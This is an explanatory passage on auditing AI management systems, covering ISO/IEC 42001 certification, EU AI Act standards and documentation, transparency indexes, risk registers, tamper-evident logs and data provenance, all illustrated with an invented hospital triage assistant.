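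A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. The certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before granting a certificate. If the certifier can't verify the correction within six months, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan for correction is enough, so a company can be certified before it has corrected every fault.

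People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision. The certificate gives the scope, the dates and the version of the statement of applicability, with a notice that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The company may mention the certificate in a brochure, but it can't put the certifier's mark on the assistant.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit within 12 months of the certification decision and again the following year, then audits the whole system for recertification in the third. A surveillance audit can cover less of the system, but it has to include complaints, earlier nonconformities, internal audits and any changes. The certifier can also visit unannounced to investigate a complaint. It suspends the certificate if the company refuses the required visits or seriously fails to meet the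 standard, and withdraws it or narrows its scope if the company does not fix the problem.

The company must promptly report major changes in its management system, but the model's developer could release several new versions in the year between audits without the company changing its procedures. The company's own rules determine whether anyone retests the assistant after each release, and the auditors may not learn for months whether anyone did.

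The public sees little of the audit process. Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the report on what the auditors examined and which faults they found is confidential and goes to the client. The certifier does not have to disclose the statement of applicability on request either. ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42001, which contains the audit criteria.

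### Who checks the certifier

Clients pay their certifiers, so a certifier that often refused certificates might lose business to a more lenient one. In accreditation, another body, such as NABCB in India, checks the certifier. On NABCB's form, the certifier lists the procedure that meets each clause, and NABCB's assessors mark whether it complies. Certifiers can generally sell certificates without accreditation, so a reader should also look for an accreditation body's name.

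ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their clients' internal audits, even under another name. Certifiers also may not outsource certification work.

The standard also sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training, and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed someone back to the relevant part of the management system. For the patient with sepsis, the team would need to trace the harm back to the lack of a separate test for patients who need an interpreter.

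*BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), published by BSI, the UK standards body, links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market. Audit team leaders normally need to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but because the market is new, three information-security audits are enough for up to two years after the year of publication. During this period, a team leader may never have audited an AI management system. Any certificate issued in the 19 months between the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 predates the AI-specific rules.

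The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bases the length of an audit on the number of people involved in developing and running the AI, and then adjusts the result. The triage assistant rates 6,000 patients a month, but only a dozen people may work on it. Unless the adjustments make up for this, a small team whose system affects many people will get a short audit.

### What 60 clean records can establish

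Auditors rarely read every record. Suppose a nurse has to confirm each of the assistant's ratings before it takes effect. An auditor draws 60 of April's 6,000 ratings at random and finds that a nurse confirmed all 60.

Let *p* be the true share of ratings that nobody confirmed. The chance that a randomly drawn rating has a confirmation is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 60 have one is (1 − *p*)^60. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this chance. To find the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, set the chance equal to 0.05:

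> (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05
>
> 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.9513
>
> *p* ≈ 0.0487, or about 4.9%

The auditor's sample of 60 clean records rules out a true failure rate above about 4.9% at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of drawing 60 clean records would have been less than 5%. Failures could still have occurred, and a rate of 4.87% would mean about 292 unconfirmed ratings in April alone.

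The same calculation gives the limits for other sample sizes.

| Random records with no failure | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 60 | Above 4.9% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 3,744 | Above 0.08% |

The last row corresponds to 1 failure in 1,250, the rate at which the assistant missed heart attacks in the hospital's first test. At that rate, a sample of 60 patients would have about a 95% chance of containing no missed heart attack. A sample this size can help check whether staff follow a routine, but it is very unlikely to catch rare, serious failures. One failure among the 60 would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

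The calculation assumes a large set of records, and the limit would be somewhat lower for a small one. More importantly, the auditor has to draw the sample at random from the complete set. If the hospital picks the 60 records, the 4.9% figure is meaningless. The auditor also has to be able to recognise a failure, but if a nurse clicks "confirm" without reading the rating, the record will not show it.

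The certification rules reproduced by NABCB call for "appropriate sampling", which need not be random. An auditor checking medical records, for example, may find problems faster by picking night shifts or weeks when the senior doctor was away, but can't then calculate a limit on the rate of problems across all the records. The rules require auditors to tell the client that sampling introduces uncertainty and to include a disclaimer about it in the audit report. The report is confidential, so people who see only the certificate may never read the disclaimer.

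### An orderly process and a safe system

The main objection to certification is that a company can follow orderly procedures and still be managing a dangerous system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the certificate as evidence of a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, not evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It adds that the certifiers' own standard makes this clear. The required notice about labelling makes a narrower point, but it does state that the certificate should not be treated as approval of a product.

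*CEDAR-42001* (2026) raises the same objection about AI that controls physical machines, since ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes neither a design for such machines nor a level of technical security. The paper proposes adding a separate diagnosis of the system's safety and security to each audit finding, and applies this to a past incident with a Cruise robotaxi. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue has detailed criteria for assessing a single AI application, including its fairness, reliability and safety. The hospital could use such criteria to decide whether the assistant is good enough, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not determine.

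The standard's defenders can accept most of this and still argue that the process matters. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends making red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, part of the management system. Testing can then continue when staff, suppliers or products change, and outside auditors can confirm that it takes place. The hospital's missing comparison for August shows why this is useful.

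Companies can also build on their existing management systems. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK began by matching the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to the systems it already had, particularly the one for information security, and added measures for its AI assistant and an internal audit programme. This is the company's own account, and it shows that the approach is workable, but not that it made the assistant safer.

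The defenders also cite ISO/IEC 42006, which requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the client has achieved its objectives, not just whether the right documents exist. But the client sets those objectives. If the hospital had chosen a limit of 5% instead of 2%, April's result for patients who needed an interpreter would have counted as a success.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, in a sample published by ISO (2025), suggests that a scheme for certifying AI products can take a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating checks. The certificate would then cover the organisation, and product tests would cover the system. This seems the right division of labour, but someone has to write the product criteria.

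A certificate is still useful, although the objection is correct about what it proves. A hospital's valid certificate gives outsiders some reason to believe that the hospital looks for faults and responds to them. A buyer who wants to know how often the assistant misses a heart attack still has to ask for the test results.

### European standards for the AI Act

The EU is developing standards that draw more of their content from law. European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave this work to JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021.

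ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this legal status. It became a European standard in 2026, and the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) sells it as one, but not all European standards are harmonised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 will have done much of the work, but the company will not get the legal presumption.

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* (2026), it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of such systems to have a quality management system. It is meant to help them meet regulatory requirements, whereas a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has more freedom to choose its own objectives.

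JTC 21's draft standard reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies and others can comment, on 30 October 2025, only nine months before the rules for many high-risk systems were originally due to apply. At that point, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) gave a planned publication date of 31 January 2027, about six months after the rules' original start date.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to let standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. JTC 21 would then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so a first edition could appear with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. It is unclear whether EN 18286 skipped the formal vote, because a later CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry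 records the close of a vote on formal approval on 11 June 2026.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, says the harmonised standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and came into force on 14 October. On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

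Risk management is further behind. The European Commission's undated *General FAQ* lists it among the harmonised standards in development, along with data quality and human oversight. EN 18286 was the first to receive its reference, so no standard on risk management had one before October. The Estonian standards body EVS, passing on news from CEN-CENELEC, describes EN 18286 as one of the first in a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

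JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 23894, which covers risk management, as a European standard in 2024. But the standard is guidance, and ISO defines risk more broadly than the AI Act does, so the committee can't simply reuse it for the Act. It has to write new European texts or modify international ones, then take them through an enquiry and normally a vote, which probably explains part of the delay.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the lack of harmonised standards and final guidance was making the August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses. Because of the delay, the EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The extra time should help companies that want to know what an auditor will expect before they build their systems.

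The process has drawn complaints about its transparency as well as its speed. According to the case file of the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, someone preparing a report on the process met Commission staff in January 2025 and asked which transparency rules applied to CEN and CENELEC and how diverse the experts on JTC 21 were. The case ended with a request for more openness in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, when EN 18286 was already in force.

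## Documents and logs that auditors examine

Whichever standard an auditor uses, most of the evidence is written. At the hospital with the triage assistant, this evidence consists of descriptions of the system, records of decisions about it, and logs that the software writes while it runs.

| Record | Examples | What an auditor can learn from it | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Technical documentation, model card, system card | What the system is for, how its makers built it and how it did in tests | Whether staff use it as described |
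| Decision record | Risk register, release approval | Who knew of a risk, what they decided, when and why | Whether anyone carried out the decision |
| Operational log | Ratings, confirmations, changes of settings | What the system did at a given moment, and who was using it | Whether it did the right thing |

### Technical documentation for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets out in detail what a description should contain. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 11*, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. Authorities and notified bodies must be able to assess from it whether the system complies. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* gives the minimum contents:

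1. A general description, including the system's purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions for use.
2. How the provider developed it, including design choices, architecture, computing resources, training data, human oversight, testing and cybersecurity.
3. How it works and how people monitor and control it, including its limitations, its accuracy for specific groups and foreseeable unintended outcomes.
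4. Why the performance metrics suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's lifecycle.
7. The harmonised standards the provider applied, or what it did instead.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity.
9. The arrangements for evaluating performance once the system is on the market.

Most of these items call for a "description", which a provider could supply in vague prose. Item 2 is stricter about testing and requires "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". An auditor can compare those dates with the release date and interview the people who signed. Item 2 also calls for the reasons behind key design choices and trade-offs.

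The accuracy figures in item 3 would have given the hospital a reason to test accuracy separately for patients who need an interpreter, if it had thought of them as a group.

Small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps" may supply the same elements in a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

The hospital built its assistant on another company's model, so its own file can be only as good as the information that company provides. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents. One goes to the authorities on request and includes the training and testing process and evaluation results. The other is for companies that build on the model.

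The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the set for those companies. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on the list, but the hospital could argue that it needs them because Article 53 says these companies should get "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

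Developers can show that they comply by using a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which includes a Model Documentation Form. In IBF Solutions' copy, *Model Documentation Form*, crosses beside each item show whether it is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Developers should give these companies the items marked for them without waiting for a request. They provide the items for the AI Office and national authorities only when the AI Office asks for them and states its legal basis and purpose.

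The first fields reproduced in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* cover the developer's legal name, a unique identifier for the model, the names of its public versions and evidence of its authenticity. An auditor can use the identifier to check whether the developer has documented the version in the hospital's logs.

An organisation that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. Its commitments then cover only the modification, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. If this applied to the hospital, an auditor would need files from two companies to get a full description of one model. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both sets of documents, so a hospital that used one might get only what the developer chose to publish.

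### How complete model cards are

Many developers also publish model cards, short documents on a model's intended use, performance, limitations and fairness. System cards cover large language models and similar systems, and include more about risks to society and the measures against them. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) compares such formats and reports that developers scatter information over several files, cover performance more than risk, and write in ways that make projects hard to compare.

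*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings). The sample is small, and the figures measure only whether a card covers a topic, not whether the information is correct.

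Model cards can also be inaccurate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance others got from the models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. If language models start to write the cards, as that paper's title suggests, a complete card will take less effort to produce and will be weaker evidence that anyone thought about its contents.

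### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models and their practices. Its third edition dates from December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported on it in October 2026.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern inputs such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 sent in reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute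 scores or disclose more, and this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69.

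The averages before and after that fall come from largely different indicators and a different set of companies. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new to the index and scored a combined 86 points. The other nine companies averaged about 49.

Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

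Wan and colleagues report that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This gap matters to anyone who relies on published test results, because a model that has already seen the test questions may score well from memory. Even a company's good score on the index only places it at the "announced" level of adoption, because the researchers did not inspect internal records.

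### An entry in the risk register

A risk register lists known risks and the decision about each one. The OECD suggests that senior managers and the departments that implement AI policies share and document these decisions, but enterprises can choose the format. The entry below continues the invented hospital case and shows the response to April's results.

| Field | Entry R-017 |
|---|---|
| Opened | 4 May, by the senior doctor |
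| System | Triage assistant, version 2.3 |
| Risk | The assistant rates patients who need an interpreter as less urgent than they are, and they wait too long |
| Evidence | April comparison: 9 of 300 such patients rated too low (3%), against 57 of 5,700 others (1%) |
| Severity | High, because a delay could kill or permanently injure someone |
| Likelihood | Medium, at about 1 patient in 33 |
| Limit | 2% of any patient group in a month |
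| Decision | Switch the assistant off for these patients; nurses rate them unaided |
| Owner and deadline | Head of the emergency department, by the end of 5 May |
| Condition for switching back on | A repaired version passes a repeat test and the medical director signs the release approval |
| Remaining risk | Nurses may also rate these patients too low; the senior doctor checks each month |
| Next review | 1 June |
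| Approved | Head of the emergency department, signed 4 May |

An auditor can check from the figures that 3% counts as "medium" under the hospital's policy. A separate release approval would record which version the medical director approved, when, and based on which test results.

### A log record, and how an auditor matches it

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after its release, and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

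The Act sets no such minimum for other systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so it derives this from the purposes of record-keeping. For example, a company has to log inputs to find the ones that cause unwanted behaviour, and it needs a unique identifier for each dataset to trace a model back to its training data.

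The hospital therefore designs its own log. This is the record of the switch-off:

| Field | Log entry 48213 |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 May, 12:10:32 UTC |
| Event | Change of setting |
| Change | Ratings for patients marked "interpreter needed": on to off |
| Account | Head of the emergency department |
| Software version | 2.3 |
| Reason | R-017 |
| Fingerprint of entry 48212 | 9c41…e2 |
| Fingerprint of this entry | 5b7d…08 |

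The auditor searches the log for "R-017" and compares the two records. The person, the version and the group of patients match. The log uses universal time, so 12:10 was 14:10 at the hospital, within the deadline. The auditor then looks for any later rating of a patient marked "interpreter needed" and finds none.

So far, the hospital seems to have done what it decided. But the search depends on someone marking patients correctly, so the auditor asks the interpreting service for its bookings. In the following week, the service interpreted for 70 emergency patients, but only 63 of them have the mark in the log. Reception had not ticked the box for the other seven, and the assistant rated them as usual. The head of the department carried out the decision on time, but the change failed to protect one in ten of these patients. The auditor could not have found this from the register and the log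 alone, because both depend on the same tick box.

Auditors should also pick settings changes from the log and look for the decision behind each one. Otherwise, they would miss an engineer who switched the assistant back on without asking anyone.

### What makes a log trustworthy

Auditors can't rely on this comparison if someone could have rewritten the log before the audit. The log first needs accurate time stamps, so all the hospital's computers should take their time from a common source and record the time zone, especially as the company operates in two countries. If two clocks differ by an hour, an auditor may conclude that a nurse confirmed a rating before the assistant made it.

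Access control limits who can read, add to or change the log. The head of the department needs to be able to switch the assistant off, but she should not be able to edit the record of when she did so. A separate system, which the log's administrators do not control, should record what they do.

The hospital also has to keep the log long enough for auditors to examine it. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for an annual audit. If the hospital deleted each entry after six months, auditors who came in November would find nothing from April, the month in which the assistant underrated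 the patient with sepsis. That is a good reason to keep triage logs longer, although data protection law may limit how long the hospital can keep patients' details.

Hash chaining makes later changes to a log visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change gives a different one. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

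A toy version shows how this works. Suppose each entry contains only an urgency rating, and the software calculates the fingerprint like this, starting from 10:

> new fingerprint = last two digits of (7 × previous fingerprint + rating)

The assistant rates three patients 3, 4 and 2. The second patient has sepsis, and someone later changes her rating from 4 to 2 to make it look as if the assistant had recognised the danger.

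| Entry | Original rating | Original fingerprint | Altered rating | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73 | 3 | 73 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 07 | 2 | 93 |

The third rating is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint has changed from 07 to 93 because it depends on the second fingerprint. An auditor who recalculates the chain will see that the stored fingerprints no longer match. A forger could find a different entry with the same two-digit fingerprint in minutes, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

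A forger with full control of the log could still recalculate and replace every later fingerprint. To guard against this, the hospital can send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every night. If the outsider holds 07 and the hospital's log now ends in 93, someone has changed the log. The hospital can also delete old entries without breaking the chain, provided it keeps the fingerprint of the last entry it deleted. But a hash chain does not protect against an entry that was false from the start or an event that the software never recorded.

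### Logs for agents that call tools

While the triage assistant produces one rating, which a nurse accepts or overrules, an AI agent carries out a task in several steps and can use other software along the way (a "tool call"). Suppose the hospital lets an agent order blood tests. A nurse requests a test for one patient, the agent opens the wrong patient's record, and the laboratory system accepts the order. If the log contains only the nurse's request and the agent's final message, "Blood test ordered", an auditor can't tell that anything went wrong.

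The log therefore needs several more things:

- the original instruction, and who gave it
- every tool call, with the exact values the agent sent and the reply it received
- calls that failed or that the system blocked
- the account and permissions the agent used, separate from those of the nurse
- any human approval, and what information that person saw before giving it
- the versions of the model, its standing instructions and the tools
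- any work the agent passed to other agents

All log entries for one task should share an identifying number. *EU AI Act Implications for Log Management Systems and Compliance*, a blog post by the software maker Logdy, recommends such "correlation IDs" for logs spread over several systems. Without one, the auditor would have to guess from the timestamps which request led to each of the laboratory's orders.

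An agent's own summary of its work may be wrong, so the laboratory system, or a gateway between the agent and that system, should independently log each call the agent makes. The auditor can then compare the log with the agent's summary.

### Trade secrets and empty paperwork

Companies may object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, since a competitor could learn a lot from a list of data sources or a computing budget, but a much weaker one against showing records to an auditor or regulator in confidence. Article 53 protects trade secrets in the documents that go to other companies and requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential. The Model Documentation Form specifies which information each recipient gets.

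The index also provides some evidence that companies can disclose more than they do. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this type of transparency didn't suit companies focused on business customers, yet the three highest scorers all have that focus. A frontier developer could reply that its secrets are worth more than IBM's, and the index can't show whether that is true. A drawback of confidential disclosure is that if the AI Office never asks for a developer's file, no one outside the company may ever read it.

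The other objection is that record-keeping produces paperwork without substance. The index's history supports this. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier editions a company could earn a point with a description of its model's capabilities as broad as "text generation". Small companies also have fewer people to write the records.

More precise criteria help. For example, the 2025 index gives the point only if a company lists the capabilities it specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. Comparing records from different sources helps more, because a company can quickly write an impressive risk register but would find it much harder to invent months of logs that agree with the register, the staff rota and another organisation's bookings.

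Auditors cannot use logs to check some parts of a file, such as the reasons for a design choice. For these, an auditor has to interview the people who made the choice and compare their answers with emails and minutes from the time.

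## Tracing data and models through development

The hospital's register and logs cover single decisions and events, so an auditor can't use them to find out what went into the triage assistant. That matters if one of its datasets or models turns out to be faulty or unlawful. The hospital therefore also needs to know the provenance of each dataset and model (where it came from) and the lineage of the whole system (the steps that turned those parts into the assistant now in use). For example, provenance records might show that 12,000 patient records came from a group of clinics, but an auditor would need the lineage to find out whether those records affected yesterday's urgency ratings.

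The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) uses "provenance" for both ideas and has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a model.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. A training run is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

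Relations connect these types. For example, a training run *used* a dataset, a model *was generated by* the run, the model *was derived from* the dataset, and the run *was associated with* an engineer. The relation names are in the past tense because the record covers what happened, not what someone intended. The types and relations form a graph that an auditor can follow in either direction.

### Building the hospital's record

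The hospital's software team made version 2.3 of the assistant by fine-tuning the model it had bought access to, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The team used 48,000 of the hospital's triage notes and 12,000 from the clinics. As before, the case and its numbers are invented.

| Stage | PROV type | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Entity | 12,000 clinic notes and 48,000 hospital notes, with the date and fingerprint of each file |
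| Licence | Entity | The contract with the clinics: permitted uses, end date, and what happens to trained models if the clinics withdraw |
| Filtering run | Activity | The script that removed names and dropped 5,000 duplicates, its version, and the engineer who ran it |
| Dataset version | Entity | Dataset 1, with 55,000 notes, of which 11,000 came from the clinics |
| Base model | Entity | The name, version and supplier of the bought model |
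| Training run | Activity | The dataset and base model used, the settings, the code version, and the start and end times |
| Fine-tuned model | Entity | Version 2.3, with its test report |
| Deployment | Activity | Where version 2.3 runs, since when, and who approved it |

An auditor can start by checking that the record counts add up. If 60,000 notes went into the filtering run and the script dropped 5,000, the dataset should contain 55,000. A total of 58,000 would mean that notes had come from somewhere else or that the script had not run as described.

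PROV has no built-in relation for licences, but W3C designed it for use in any field, so the hospital can add the contract number as an attribute of the clinic notes. A PROV record can also include the plan an agent meant to follow. If the hospital records its filtering procedure as a plan, an auditor can compare it with what the script did.

The dataset's fingerprint is the same kind of hash that protects the hospital's log. When the training software starts, it calculates the fingerprint of the file it is about to read and saves it in the training record. If this matches the fingerprint in the dataset register, the team trained the model on the registered file and not on an edited copy with the same name. A match doesn't show whether the notes are accurate or whether the hospital was allowed to use them.

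A fingerprint can't link a note to the version without the patient's name, because any edit the script makes changes the fingerprint. The hospital should therefore give every note an identifier on arrival and keep it through each filtering run. Some tools calculate similarity fingerprints, which are close when two texts are nearly the same. These can help find copies with small changes, although someone still needs to check each match.

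### The clinics withdraw their notes

In May the team fixed how the assistant rated patients who needed an interpreter. The team had few notes on such patients, so it used another company's model to generate 2,000 synthetic ones, with 300 of the clinics' notes as examples. It combined the synthetic notes with newer notes from the hospital and left out the clinics' original notes. The result was version 2.4, which now runs in the emergency department. Version 2.3 remains on trial in the company's second hospital, and a separate model writes appointment reminders.

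Without the filtering and training runs, the graph looks like this:

```
clinic notes + hospital notes      -> dataset 1
dataset 1 + bought model           -> version 2.3    -> second hospital

clinic notes + other model         -> synthetic notes
hospital notes + synthetic notes   -> dataset 2
dataset 2 + bought model           -> version 2.4    -> emergency department

hospital notes                     -> dataset 3
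dataset 3 + bought model           -> reminder model -> appointment reminders
```

In July the clinics discover that they did not properly tell their patients about this use, so they withdraw permission. The hospital follows the graph forward from "clinic notes". One path leads through dataset 1 to version 2.3 and the second hospital. The other leads through the synthetic notes to version 2.4 and the emergency department. A search of dataset 2 for the clinics' notes would have found none, because the link runs through text that another model wrote.

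Suppose the reminder model's filtering run opened both sets of notes but discarded all the clinics' notes because they contained no appointment dates. The run *used* the clinic notes and *generated* dataset 3, but that does not mean dataset 3 was derived from those notes. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint. Under PROV, the people who keep the record decide when one thing derives from another, so an auditor should check the claim against the run's counts, which here would be 12,000 clinic notes in and none out.

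The graph identifies the affected systems, but what to do about them depends on the contract and on data protection law. Deleting the clinics' notes does not change a model that has already learned from them, so the hospital may have to retrain both versions from the purchased model, using new synthetic notes. The graph also does not show how much the 300 examples influenced version 2.4, and the effect may be tiny. The hospital should keep the old entries and mark the notes as withdrawn, because an auditor may later need to know what the assistant was made from in June.

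### Bills of materials, and where the trail ends

An AI bill of materials lists the components in one release of a system, such as models, datasets and code libraries, along with their licences. Software companies already make such lists so they can find every product containing a faulty library. Two common formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

The list is easier to exchange than a full graph, and a buyer can reasonably ask for one in a contract. But it may contain only the direct components. A list for version 2.4 could have accurately named the bought model, the hospital notes and the synthetic notes, and the hospital would still have missed the clinics' withdrawal. Each component on the list needs a link to its own history.

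The hospital knows the bought model's name, version and supplier, but has little other history to link to. It can't calculate the model's fingerprint because it bought access and never received the model file. If the clinics had once published sample notes on their website, the developer might have collected them as training data, and then even a retrained assistant would be derived from the clinics' data. The hospital can't rule this out from its graph. The graph has the same gap for the model that wrote the synthetic notes.

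The hospital can still record the source of each statement. The W3C standard lets users group statements into a bundle, which is itself an entity with an author and a date. The hospital could keep the supplier's account of the bought model in one bundle and the output of its own training software in another. An auditor could then see which parts of the graph rely on the supplier's account.

### What the rules ask for

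The OECD's accountability principle calls for datasets, processes and decisions to be traceable. In PROV, datasets are entities, processes are activities, and a decision is an activity for which a named agent was responsible. The hospital's graph covers datasets and processes well, but it needs links to the risk register and the release approvals to cover decisions.

The OECD's due diligence guidance is more specific. It describes traceability as essential to auditing and suggests that enterprises document, "where relevant and feasible", their data sources, how they collected and processed the data, the complete code with its libraries, and the parameters and computing requirements needed to reproduce the outputs. The list omits licences and base models, although the guidance separately recommends monitoring pre-trained models. Companies can keep the record private, because the OECD does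 not expect them to disclose proprietary datasets unless the law requires it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. One part identifies the provider and the model and gives the size of the training data in very broad ranges. Another lists the main data sources, and the last deals with matters such as copyright and the removal of illegal content. The summary covers every stage of training, but providers need not include documents that a model only looks up while answering a question.

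The amount of detail depends on the source:

| Source of the data | What the provider has to publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Limited information |
| Other private datasets | A name if the dataset is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the collection period, the type of content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
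| Users of the provider's services | Minimal information |
| Output of other models | The names of general-purpose models on the market; for others, a description |

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains, or the top 1,000. If a large developer scraped a million domains, it would list 100,000, and the site of a small group of clinics would probably not be among them. The European Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular unlisted site and trained on its content. If the hospital counted as the provider of its modified model, its summary would cover only the data it had added, but would have to name the model it had modified.

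A provider that does not comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. An auditor would need the crawler's logs to test the list of domains, and the summary does not give outsiders access to them.

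The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to the Spanish government's open data portal (datos.gob.es, 2025). Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries as of 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of those companies had released updated models since the template came out. The count predates the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, so it reflects how companies behaved before they could be fined, and more may have published since.

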